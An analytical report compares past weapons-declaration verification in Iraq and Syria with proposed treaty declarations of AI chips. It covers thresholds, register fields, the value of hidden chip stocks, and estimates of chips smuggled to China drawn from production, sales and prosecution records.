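Iraq's declaration of its chemical weapons also had large gaps. In July 1998 inspectors found a document showing that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared, so more bombs might have remained in 1991. Iraqi officials took the document away and refused to return it. Iraq also said it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent, and argued that they no longer mattered because the agent would have decayed. Inspectors then recovered a dozen mustard shells from a former storage site and found that the agent was still 94% to 97% pure.

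### How 10,000 litres of anthrax became a presumption

UN inspectors left Iraq at the end of 1998 and returned in November 2002 under a new body, the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Hans Blix, the former head of the IAEA, led it. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), dated 6 March, grouped about 100 open questions into 29 clusters.

The gap in Iraq's anthrax declaration was among the most serious. Iraq had declared 8,445 litres. UNSCOM had estimated that Iraq's fermenters could have produced between 22,000 and 39,000 litres, and that the missing growth media would have been enough for between 15,000 and 25,000 litres. Even the lowest of these figures is about 6,500 litres more than Iraq declared. But these are estimates of how much Iraq could have made, and it may have made less, since fermenters can stand idle or be used to grow something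 else, and growth media can spoil.

UNSCOM had found traces of anthrax on equipment at a vaccine plant where Iraq said it had never produced any, and a senior scientist there said the fermenters had been running in early January 1991. UNMOVIC also had information it called credible that Iraq had possessed 7,000 litres more biological agent during the Gulf War than it declared.

It calculated that the fermenters at the vaccine plant and Al Hakam could have made about 7,000 litres of anthrax in the first two weeks of 1991. That would have taken about 140 kg of yeast extract, a growth medium, and Iraq had reported 167 kg of it lost or stolen. The two amounts are close, but they show only that the extra production was possible.

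UNMOVIC had information suggesting that Iraq had stored about 10,000 litres of anthrax away from Al Hakam during the war. It thought Iraq was unlikely to have brought this back to Al Hakam for destruction in July 1991, because inspectors might have arrived at any time and Iraqi staff had been cleaning the site to hide its purpose. UNMOVIC concluded that the destruction Iraq described had probably not happened, and that there was a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres still existed or at least had not been destroyed.

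The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. Even if Iraq did not destroy the anthrax at Al Hakam in July 1991, it could have destroyed it elsewhere or at another time. UNMOVIC recognised this possibility, since it asked Iraq for proof of any destruction that took place later than declared.

Some gaps were less dangerous than others. UNMOVIC judged that any botulinum toxin left over from 1991 would no longer be active. It still wanted to know how much Iraq had made, mainly because fermenters could not produce anthrax while they were being used for botulinum toxin.

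American officials used the open questions to argue that Iraq was hiding weapons. On 11 March 2003 the White House's *Global Message* (2003) cited the 29 clusters and listed anthrax among them. Another White House text said Iraq had failed to account for at least 2,160 kg of growth media, enough for 26,000 litres of anthrax. The 26,000 litres was an estimate of what Iraq could have made, but in September 2002 President George W. Bush had already spoken of "the stockpiles of anthrax that we know he [Saddam Hussein] has".

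### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the United States sent the Iraq Survey Group to search for the weapons. The Senate Armed Services Committee held a hearing on the results on 6 October 2004, published as *The Report of the Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence* (2005). Senator Carl Levin said at the hearing that the group, with about 1,750 staff, had visited 1,200 suspect sites in 15 months. He said it had found no stockpiles and no evidence that Iraq had any when the war began.

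Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* reported that Charles Duelfer, a former UN inspector who directed the investigation, testified that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles after the 1991 war. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, quoted him as saying that he could not definitively answer some questions about retained stocks or rule out that Iraq had moved materials abroad, but that in his judgement "retained stocks do not exist". Investigators could have missed a few containers in a country the size of Iraq, but they are much less likely to have missed an arsenal, since they controlled the territory and could question the people who had run the programmes.

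Iraqi scientists told the group that they had dumped some of the missing anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces in 1991 and had been too afraid of him to admit it. If so, UNMOVIC was right to doubt that Iraq had destroyed all its anthrax at Al Hakam, but wrong to presume that the rest might still exist.

Iraq had encouraged the suspicion by lying to inspectors for years. It could also have resumed making mustard agent within three to six months. According to the committee's chairman, Senator John Warner, the investigation showed that Saddam had deliberately created uncertainty about his weapons to deter his neighbours and gain concessions. A government may therefore obstruct inspectors even when it has no stock to hide. That is also a reason for caution in interpreting North Korea's refusal of access, although laboratory results had already contradicted its declaration.

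The 1995 discrepancy was much stronger evidence than the discrepancies of 2003. In 1995 UNSCOM knew how much growth media Iraq had bought and could show that hospitals had no use for it. The packaging, the types of media and the ministry's other purchases all contradicted the innocent explanation. In 2003 inspectors were comparing a rough estimate of past production with an undocumented claim of destruction. They had not ruled out that Iraq had made less than it could have, or had destroyed more than it could prove.

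### The record that would have closed the account

In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that it still had forbidden items or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused. The Security Council had made Iraq responsible for full disclosure, and Iraq controlled the most basic information. Putting the burden of proof on Iraq was reasonable, because inspectors should not certify what they cannot verify. But a government that had destroyed its weapons without keeping records had no good way to meet that burden.

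The best record would have been UNSCOM's own. If Iraq had presented its anthrax in 1991, as the Security Council required, inspectors could have measured the volume in each container, taken samples and watched the destruction.

After Iraq carried out the destruction on its own, UNSCOM asked for the orders and for field reports on how staff had carried them out. For a complete accounting, those reports would have had to identify every container and munition, its contents and volume, when and where it was destroyed, and who was responsible. Inspectors would also have needed the fermenter logs, because even a perfect list of what Iraq destroyed could not show that it had made nothing else. With both sets of records, they could have compared the litres produced with the amounts used in tests, put into weapons or destroyed.

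Documents alone would not have been enough, because Iraq's government had "recreated" hospital records and invented the destruction of six missiles. Inspectors would have had to date the documents, as they did in South Africa, and match them with physical evidence such as numbered containers. Soil samples could not replace these records. In February 2003 Iraq suggested using advanced technology to investigate the site where it had dumped the agents, but UNMOVIC doubted that this would resolve the matter.

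### Syria's declaration and its amendments

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, led the United States to threaten air strikes. The convention requires its members to declare all their chemical weapons to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients for making them, about 1,200 unfilled munitions, and 41 facilities at 23 sites. The last of the declared chemicals left the country in June 2014.

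Checking that Syria's declaration was complete proved much harder than removing what it listed. In April 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team, which questioned Syrian officials, examined documents and took samples. By 2021 Syria had amended the declaration 17 times. The additions included a plant for producing ricin, a poison made from castor beans. Each addition of something that had existed in 2013 revealed an omission in the previous version, but the team could not infer from it that nothing else was missing.

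By late 2024 the team had raised 26 issues and resolved seven. The OPCW said the other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. The number of issues is a poor guide to the size of any hidden stock, since one might concern a laboratory and another thousands of bombs. Some of the uncertainty resembled Iraq's. Reuters reported in 2017 that Syria claimed to have converted at least 2,000 chemical bomb casings into conventional weapons, and that inspectors could not account for them.

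But investigators of a chemical attack in Syria found evidence against the government that did not depend on a material balance. In October 2017 a joint investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun that April, nearly three years after the last declared chemicals had left the country. Investigators found that the sarin had probably been made with a precursor from Syria's original stockpile. Syria and Russia rejected the findings. If the investigators were right, Syria had probably kept back some of that stockpile, which is much stronger evidence of an omission than missing paperwork.

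### Syria since December 2024

Bashar al-Assad's government fell on 8 December 2024. Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites within days, and the OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, warned that such strikes could destroy evidence. The strikes could also have destroyed weapons before anyone recorded what was there, leaving inspectors with the same kind of gap in the records as in Iraq.

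Arias met Syria's new leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, in Damascus in February 2025, and OPCW teams began visiting sites in March. That spring the OPCW said there might be more than 100 sites connected with the old programme, compared with the 23 that Syria had declared in 2013. These were places to investigate, and some may never have held weapons.

By late 2025 inspectors had visited around twenty sites, interviewed people who had worked in the programme, and collected thousands of documents, but the 19 issues remained open. The new authorities have little reason to defend Assad's declaration, but they did not write it and have to find out for themselves what his officials left out.

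## What a state would declare about its AI chips, and how large an omission would matter

Iraq and Syria knew what they had to declare. No treaty in force requires a state to declare its AI chips, so nobody has settled what such a declaration should include. Researchers have published several proposals, which differ widely on which chips a state would have to list and how many it could leave out before the omission became dangerous.

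### The November 2025 draft agreement

One of the most concrete proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP), and runs above 10^22 would need its approval. The four researchers accept that there is no political will for such a treaty yet, and they describe many of its numbers as best guesses.

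The declaration rules apply to clusters, which are groups of AI chips that can work on one task. The draft measures them in H100-equivalents, using the computing speed of Nvidia's H100 chip as the unit. Any set of chips with more capacity or memory than 16 H100s counts as a covered cluster. Chips in the same place count together even if they are not connected. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would therefore be covered if they were in one building.

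Within 120 days of the agreement entering into force, each state would have to find all its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register would give the location, type and quantity of the chips, how they are connected, and their serial numbers or other identifiers "where available". The state would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

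Broken and surplus chips would count as working ones until the coalition's technical body had certified their destruction. Without this rule, a state could write off working chips as scrap, or repair broken ones later. The rule also avoids what happened in Iraq, where the government destroyed weapons on its own and then could not prove how many.

An appendix gives a different timetable. Authorities would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would have two years to find clusters of 16 to 100. So a state that had not registered a 50-chip cluster by day 121 would be in breach of the treaty text but on the appendix's schedule. Inspectors could hardly treat such an omission as a sign of cheating until the two years were up.

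Even a complete register would not list every AI chip. Sets of up to 16 H100-equivalents could stay outside the declared facilities, as long as nobody combined them or used them for banned training. This would make it harder to reconcile the chips a state has bought with those it registers. Suppose a state has bought 500,000 H100-equivalents and registers 480,000. The other 20,000 might be in a secret data centre, or in 1,250 lawful sets of 16. Scher and colleagues do not expect many of these loose chips to be unaccounted for once the clusters are catalogued. Inspectors would still need a figure for them, so a declaration should include at least a national total for chips outside clusters.

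### What the other proposals ask for

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine ways to verify an AI agreement without drafting a complete one. They suggest locating the chips once at the start and monitoring them from then on. The first count could come from a state's own report, which inspectors would check by visiting data centres and counting the chips. This needs no new technology. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because improving training methods could let many separate sites train a model together. Sites with about 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large training run, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

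Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, set a much higher minimum. They cover only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, to avoid intruding on smaller activities. They distinguish checking what a state has declared from making sure that it has no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips, which is close to the distinction between correctness and completeness.

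*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals, including these three and *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. According to that comparison, the Oxford report includes inspections of chip factories, tracking of chip production and a registry of chip locations, but sets no threshold for how much computing matters.

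Seven of the eight proposals include a location registry. The exception in the comparison is *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and others, but that paper also describes a central registry recording who owns each chip, where it is used and to whom it is transferred.

Koopmanschap and Barten also explain that the first version of the list would matter so much because most existing chips would come under control through the declarations states make when they join. If inspectors then tracked every new chip from the factory, no more chips could reach hidden sites, and inspectors would only need to search for chips that states had left out of those first declarations.

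### The fields of a testable declaration

A state could compile much of its record of new chips from tracking data and sales reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) proposes giving each advanced chip an identifier and following it from fabrication to destruction, and compares this to the accounts kept for nuclear material. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would have producers, sellers and resellers report each transfer. Chips sold before such a registry existed would be harder to declare, because the state would have to reconstruct their history.

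South Africa's audit and Iraq's missile balance both suggest that inspectors need to know how each item arrived and what happened to those that are gone, as well as what a state currently holds. The table lists fields that would let inspectors test a chip declaration and shows whether the November 2025 draft includes them.

| Field | What inspectors could do with it | In the draft? |
|---|---|---|
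| Model and quantity | Calculate computing capacity and compare it with what is on site | Yes |
| Serial number | Find chips that a state has shown at two sites, and match chips to sales records | Where available |
| Owner | Ask for purchase records and question the people responsible | Not among the listed fields |
| Site | Visit and count | Yes |
| Acquisition date and supplier | Compare with the supplier's accounts | Not among the listed fields |
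| Transfers | Follow chips that have left | Future transfers, with custody records on request |
| Losses | Check claims of theft, fire or failure | Not among the listed fields |
| Destruction | Confirm that missing chips no longer exist | From entry into force |
| Chips in storage | Count chips that use no power | If more than 16 H100-equivalents are together |
| Chips held abroad | Check them where they are | Declared by the host state, if it is a party |

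The draft's largest gap is the period before the treaty takes effect. From the treaty's first day, owners could destroy chips only under supervision, but a state could claim to have scrapped 10,000 older chips the year before. The claim would be plausible, because owners do replace AI chips after a few years, and no certificate would exist to confirm or refute it. A declaration should therefore list past disposals and name the buyer or recycler, so that inspectors can check the claim with someone other than the state.

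The draft also leaves a gap for chips abroad, because each state is responsible only for clusters within its jurisdiction. If a government or one of its companies owns a data centre in a country outside the treaty, no party would have to register it. The draft restricts new shipments to such countries but does not specify what happens to chips already there.

Serial numbers let inspectors account for chips one by one, but a label is weak evidence that the real chip is present. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men showed inspectors non-working replica servers, with manufacturers' labels and serial numbers, in place of real ones already smuggled to China. Inspectors should therefore check that the equipment works. They could also verify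 a chip's identity using a secret key stored inside it, although Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted the key could impersonate the chip.

Some owners already keep part of this information. Under American export rules, foreign data centres that the United States has approved in advance must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald note that the general record-keeping rules do not require such logs. Licence applications and export filings record buyers and the number of chips shipped over time, but not how many are on site now.

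### What would play the part of a significant quantity

The IAEA can say that 8 kg of plutonium is roughly enough for one bomb. A number of chips has no such meaning by itself, because chips are not used up. A small cluster can do the same training as a large one if it runs for longer. The equivalent of a significant quantity therefore has to include a time limit:

chips needed = training limit ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds available)

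An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. A training run uses only part of this capacity, and 40% is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, one H100 delivers about 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, 16 deliver 2 × 10^23, and 20,000 deliver 2.5 × 10^26.

At this rate, 16 chips would take five years to reach the draft's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP, while 20,000 would take 35 hours. Scher and colleagues calculate two years for 16 chips because they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Either way, 16 chips would be an impractically slow way to exceed the threshold.

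But the draft also has a lower limit, of 10^23 FLOP, for further training of existing models. Sixteen H100s could exceed it in six months, or in about ten weeks on the draft's more generous assumptions. A state or company could do this with chips it never had to declare. Since many capable models are free to download, this seems a bigger weakness than the slow route to 10^24. The draft allows the coalition to lower the cluster threshold later, for example to eight H100-equivalents.

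The other proposals set very different limits. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Al Ramiah and her co-authors would ban training above 10^25 FLOP. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would ban it above 10^27 FLOP. The table shows how many H100s would reach each limit within a year at 40% utilisation. Its costs are based on the draft's estimate of $500,000 for 16 H100s in 2025.

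| Training limit | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP (existing models only) | 8 | $250,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 79 | $2.5 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 790 | $25 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 79,000 | $2.5 billion |

So the equivalent of a significant quantity could be 79 chips or 79,000, depending on which proposal governments adopted. The proposed cluster sizes for starting oversight vary less, but still substantially. Oversight would begin above 16 H100s under the November 2025 draft, at 10^17 FLOP per second (about 100 H100s) under Miotti and colleagues' proposal, and at about 1,000 H100s under Aguirre's.

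The disagreement is over how much training is dangerous, not over the arithmetic. Physicists know how much plutonium a bomb needs, but Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities. They chose a low limit because they think setting it too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

Scher and colleagues estimate that training took 3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, all of which were near the frontier in 2025. A state that left 16 H100s out of its declaration would need 15 to 25 years to do that much computation on them, while a state that left out 20,000 would need four to seven days.

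These figures are somewhat old, and the largest closed models probably took much more computing, though companies publish too little about them for confident estimates. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. If that has continued, a model in DeepSeek-V3's position would take about 1.5 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP in October 2026. 20,000 H100s could still do that in about a month. These estimates also assume that the chips work together efficiently, which would be harder if a state had scattered them to avoid detection.

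All of this concerns training, but running a finished model takes far fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that a check on what models are being used for would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant clusters. If an existing model could do dangerous work, such as research towards more powerful AI, omitting a few dozen chips could matter even though they were too few to train a new model.

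### How an undeclared stock gains or loses value

A hidden container of plutonium is worth about as much to a weapons programme after ten years as on the first day. A hidden stock of chips changes much faster. Some chips fail, while better algorithms let the rest achieve more. If a share s of the chips survives each year, and the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor a each year, then N chips hidden at the start are equivalent after t years to:

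N × (s × a)^t

There is little evidence on s. Scher and colleagues write that the lifecycle of an AI chip is typically only a few years. But commercial lifetimes probably depend as much on competition as on hardware, since owners also retire working chips when newer ones are cheaper to run. A secret project with no access to new chips would keep its old ones for longer. It could also store some to spare them the wear of constant use, and take parts from those that broke.

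The draft bases a on *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. It estimated that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level fell by a factor of about three each year. A single invention can reduce it by more than that. The study attributes a 7.2-fold reduction to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

At that pace, progress in algorithms would far outweigh chip failures. If a tenth of the chips failed each year, the remaining stock would still become 2.7 times as capable annually. After five years, the survivors of 100 hidden chips would be equivalent to about 14,000 chips at the start. Two-thirds of the surviving chips would have to fail every year to cancel out the progress in algorithms.

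The same trend would undermine the threshold for declarations. To guard against the same capabilities, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about five after one year, two after the second, and less than one after the third. A cluster lawfully left off the first register could become dangerous, and inspectors would have no record of it. This is another reason to ask for a national total of small holdings from the start.

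But a threefold annual gain is probably too high for a secret project. That figure comes from an open field in which thousands of researchers published their results and ran experiments on very large clusters. The draft would ban most such research. If the ban held algorithmic progress to 10% a year and 10% of the chips failed each year, the value of the stock would barely change. How much an omission matters in the long run therefore depends heavily on whether a research ban works, and that would be even harder to verify than a count of chips.

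The value of a hidden stock also depends on the limits on everyone else. Without a treaty, 20,000 H100s would soon become unimportant. If competitors increased their computing four and a half times each year, a fixed stock would lose about 95% of its relative value in two years. Under the draft agreement, nobody could lawfully train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, so a state with 20,000 hidden chips could use 250 times that limit in its first year. Scher and colleagues use similar reasoning to reject the argument that newly made chips will quickly make existing ones irrelevant. They say the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world total.

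Their argument is convincing for a treaty that freezes training. It is weaker for a rule like Baker and colleagues' example, which would let companies keep building larger models if they first tested them for dangerous capabilities. Under such a rule, a state with 20,000 ageing chips would fall behind, but it could still use them to train a model without any tests.

### Stockpiling before the declaration date

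A government that expected a freeze would therefore have a reason to acquire chips beforehand. Buying them would be legal, and each one would become more valuable if others stopped. Even a government that intended to comply might want a reserve in case its rivals did not. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips.

Negotiations would give a government plenty of warning before it had to declare its chips. South Africa used the time before its safeguards agreement to gather its highly enriched uranium for declaration. A government that wanted to hide chips could use the same period to put them into storage or ship them to a country outside the treaty.

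A state could also divide up its chips before the agreement took effect. The draft forbids states to break up or conceal clusters to avoid registering them, but this would bind them only once the agreement was in force. A state that split 10,000 H100s into 625 sets of 16 a month before that could claim that it had no covered clusters to declare. It would break the rules only if it later joined the sets together, and by then inspectors would not know where the sets were.

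Honest owners would stockpile chips too. The draft would let the coalition cap chip production, partly to prevent states from building up reserves to use after they withdrew, and a company that expected a cap would sensibly buy replacements early. A surge in orders before the deadline would therefore be poor evidence that a state was planning to cheat, though inspectors could use it to decide which purchases to ask about.

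Scher and colleagues want governments to start tracking their domestic clusters before the agreement enters into force, prioritising those above 10,000 H100-equivalents. States could also voluntarily disclose their largest sites and use intelligence to estimate what others have. On the agreement's first day, inspectors and national authorities would go to the major data centres to stop anyone from removing chips. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that there were probably no large secret state-run AI facilities yet, but expected this might change as governments recognised the stakes.

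These steps would help, but governments would have to take them before agreeing to anything. A simpler addition would be to set the accounting date in the past. Each state would declare every AI chip it had acquired since, for example, two years before negotiations began, and explain what had happened to any it no longer held. The declaration would then have to include late purchases and transfers, and omitting them would itself be a violation. A state's initial report to the IAEA does not have to include such a history.

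### Disputes over definitions and secrecy

Some omissions would come from disagreement about which chips count as AI chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and leave the precise definition to an annex. They propose measuring the capacity of the whole cluster, whatever its chips were designed for. This would stop a state from excluding chips by relabelling them, but it could also cover scientific supercomputers that have never trained an AI model.

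The unit is also a problem because an H100-equivalent measures speed, while memory also affects what a cluster can train. The draft therefore adds a memory limit of 1,280 GB, the total for 16 H100s. Nine chips as fast as an H100 but with twice the memory would exceed this limit, despite having little more than half the permitted computing speed. Unless the treaty listed the values to use for each chip model, two governments could honestly count the same equipment and disagree about whether it belonged on the register.

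Secrecy would be harder to resolve. A full register would show a company's competitors how much computing power it had, where it was and when it was expanding. The United States already keeps detailed export filings confidential for commercial and national security reasons. Baker and colleagues want verification to protect models, data and code from theft, and would prefer states to make declarations with technology that reveals as little as possible.

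The draft offers less protection than this. Its technical body would have to guard commercial and state secrets, but it would pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the governments of the United States and China. Each would then have a list of the other's AI clusters and their locations. Scher and colleagues see this as an advantage, because states could more easily disable known sites if another party broke the agreement, but a defence ministry would see the list as a set of targets.

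Military and intelligence agencies would object most strongly, since some of their computers exceed the 16-chip limit but have nothing to do with AI. The draft would allow less intrusive monitoring at sensitive sites, with more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors, but the sites would still have to be on the register. A government might leave one out to keep its location secret rather than to train a banned model, and inspectors who discovered the omission would struggle to tell which was the real reason.

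## Checking declared chips against production and sales records

A register of clusters gives inspectors the declared stock. To judge whether it is complete, they need a separate estimate of how many AI chips the state has, and much of the evidence for that lies with the companies that made, sold and shipped them. The balance is:

expected stock = domestic production + legal imports + smuggled imports − exports − verified destruction

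If the state declares fewer chips than this, the difference is the discrepancy. The last term includes only verified destruction, so an honest state with poor disposal records will show a discrepancy.

"Smuggled" here means someone broke the exporting country's law. The chips may be legal to own where they end up, and the state would be expected to declare them under a treaty like any others. But the government may not know who has some of them.

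### The records from wafer to owner

An AI chip begins as a pattern on a silicon wafer. A factory cuts the wafer into dies, and a packaging plant joins one or more dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A server maker installs the finished chips, often eight to a server, and sells the server to a reseller or directly to the owner. Each company keeps records for its own purposes, so inspectors could check one company's count against the next company's.

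| Step | Who holds the records | Concentration | Possible comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies | Chip factories, above all Taiwan's TSMC | Very high | Working dies against finished chips |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Very high | Memory stacks against finished chips |
| Packaging | Mainly TSMC | Very high | Packages against chips sold |
| Design and sale | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and a few others | High | Chips sold against chips in servers |
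| Servers | Super Micro, Dell, Gigabyte, Asus and others | Moderate | Serial numbers against delivery records |
| Resale | Distributors and brokers | Low | Purchases against sales |
| Ownership | Cloud companies, AI developers, governments | High at the top, with many small owners | Purchases against chips on site |

Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers with 60 dies on each, and 75% of the dies work. That gives 450,000 working dies. If each chip needs one die and six memory stacks, the memory makers should have supplied 2.7 million stacks. A factory that wanted to hide 60,000 chips could report that only 65% of the dies had worked and write off the rest as scrap. But it would then have to explain why its customers had bought 360,000 more memory stacks than they needed.

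Epoch AI already does a rough version of this check with public information. It estimates the leading chip designers' use of TSMC's most advanced wafers, TSMC's packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes comparing the amounts implied by chip sales with industry estimates of supply. A large gap between the two would mean that at least one is wrong. Epoch measures HBM in dollars, but inspectors would want the number of stacks.

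Public sales figures are not precise enough either. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia does not consistently break down its sales by chip, so Epoch has to infer the number of chips sold from revenue and prices. Nvidia earned $111 billion from computing products between February and October 2025. At an assumed average price of $30,000, that would be 3.7 million chips, and a 5% error in the price would change the count by about 185,000. Nvidia's own shipping records would presumably remove most of this error, so a treaty would need to give inspectors access to them.

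Customs records show goods crossing borders but describe them poorly. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* points out that Taiwan's published trade data put AI servers and cheap laptops under the same heading. Chips can also cross several borders for testing before they reach a data centre, so adding up import records may count some of them more than once.

Some entries are false. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 30 AI servers worth about $12 million that had been declared as electric components, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026).

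### World production and national holdings

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Two other Epoch estimates imply higher totals. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's holdings at about 5 million, roughly a quarter of the world's supply, which implies a total of about 20 million. Epoch's report on smuggling, discussed below, implies about 22 million at the end of 2025.

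The total is growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total has grown at the same rate, it will reach about 50 million by the end of 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPU chips it makes with Google, which have the computing power of 2 million H100s.

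Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself. The table combines these estimates. Its ranges for the world and the United States reflect differences between Epoch's publications, and its range for China reflects uncertainty about smuggling.

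| End of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| World | 20 million | 15 to 22 million |
| United States | 14 million | 11 to 16 million |
| China | 1.9 million | 1.5 to 2.8 million |

Outsiders know less about computing infrastructure in China than in the United States. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch's data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and information is hard to get.

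But the American total is so large that even a small percentage error amounts to many chips. In a year, 20,000 H100s could do 250 times the training allowed by the November 2025 draft agreement, yet they make up only about 1% of China's estimated stock and 0.14% of the American stock. The estimate for Google's TPUs alone has a confidence interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Google has mostly used these chips itself, so outsiders have few sales to count.

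Another difficulty is that a national declaration would have to divide each company's chips by country. Five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The share located in the United States is almost the same, but it doesn't cover the same chips, because these companies also have data centres abroad.

### How many chips smugglers took to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, modelled how many were smuggled into China in 2024. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates about 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

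The model covers two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and ship them on. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company as a front, buy large numbers of chips directly from server builders or chip makers, and send some of them to China. CNAS gave each unknown, such as the number of fronts and the size of their orders, a range based where possible on reported cases. It then used a computer to draw values from these ranges many times and add up the results. This is a reasonable way to show how uncertain the total is, but it misses any route that nobody has reported.

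CNAS also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The quantities implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends the estimate to the end of 2025. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's total, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch approached the number from two sides. It first listed the chips that prosecutors or journalists said had been diverted or gone missing, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations, failed shipments and undetected smuggling:

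smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

If half the alleged chips arrived and a quarter of all smuggling was detected, the estimated total is 564,000 smuggled chips. The estimate rises to 1.4 million if only 10% was detected and falls to 176,000 if 80% was. Epoch's main text uses this range of detection rates, with a median of 25%. Studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud influenced that median, so the most important number in the calculation depends on an analogy with other crimes.

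For the second estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each sold. Following CNAS, it assumed that there were between 38 and 150 vendors in 2024, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the lowest values gives fewer than 8,000 chips and multiplying the highest gives 1.8 million, though both values are unlikely to be at their lowest or highest together.

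The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. Epoch averaged them, which narrowed the interval and may overstate how much is known. Some of the same chips probably appear in both estimates, and both methods could miss a buyer who arranged everything privately. The agreement with CNAS also provides less support than it seems to, because Epoch borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS.

Smuggling alone would make estimates of China's stock uncertain by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. If China declared 1.5 million, inspectors could not tell from these estimates whether the declaration was complete or omitted almost half the stock.

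### What prosecutions add

Court cases give firmer numbers for small parts of the total. In the largest case, brought in the US in 2026 against three men linked to Super Micro, prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion worth of servers went to a front company that was redirecting them to China. Epoch converts this to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment explicitly says that $510 million worth reached China, and Epoch thinks other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did. A plea deal in another case covers 1,776 H100s.

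Singapore arrested three people in early 2025 over servers worth $390 million. By November 2026 the case had grown to five people and six companies. The latest charges concern 917 servers bought in 41 transactions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Inspectors could use details like these to correct a balance of declared chips against production and sales records, but most of the allegations are unproven and the cases take years.

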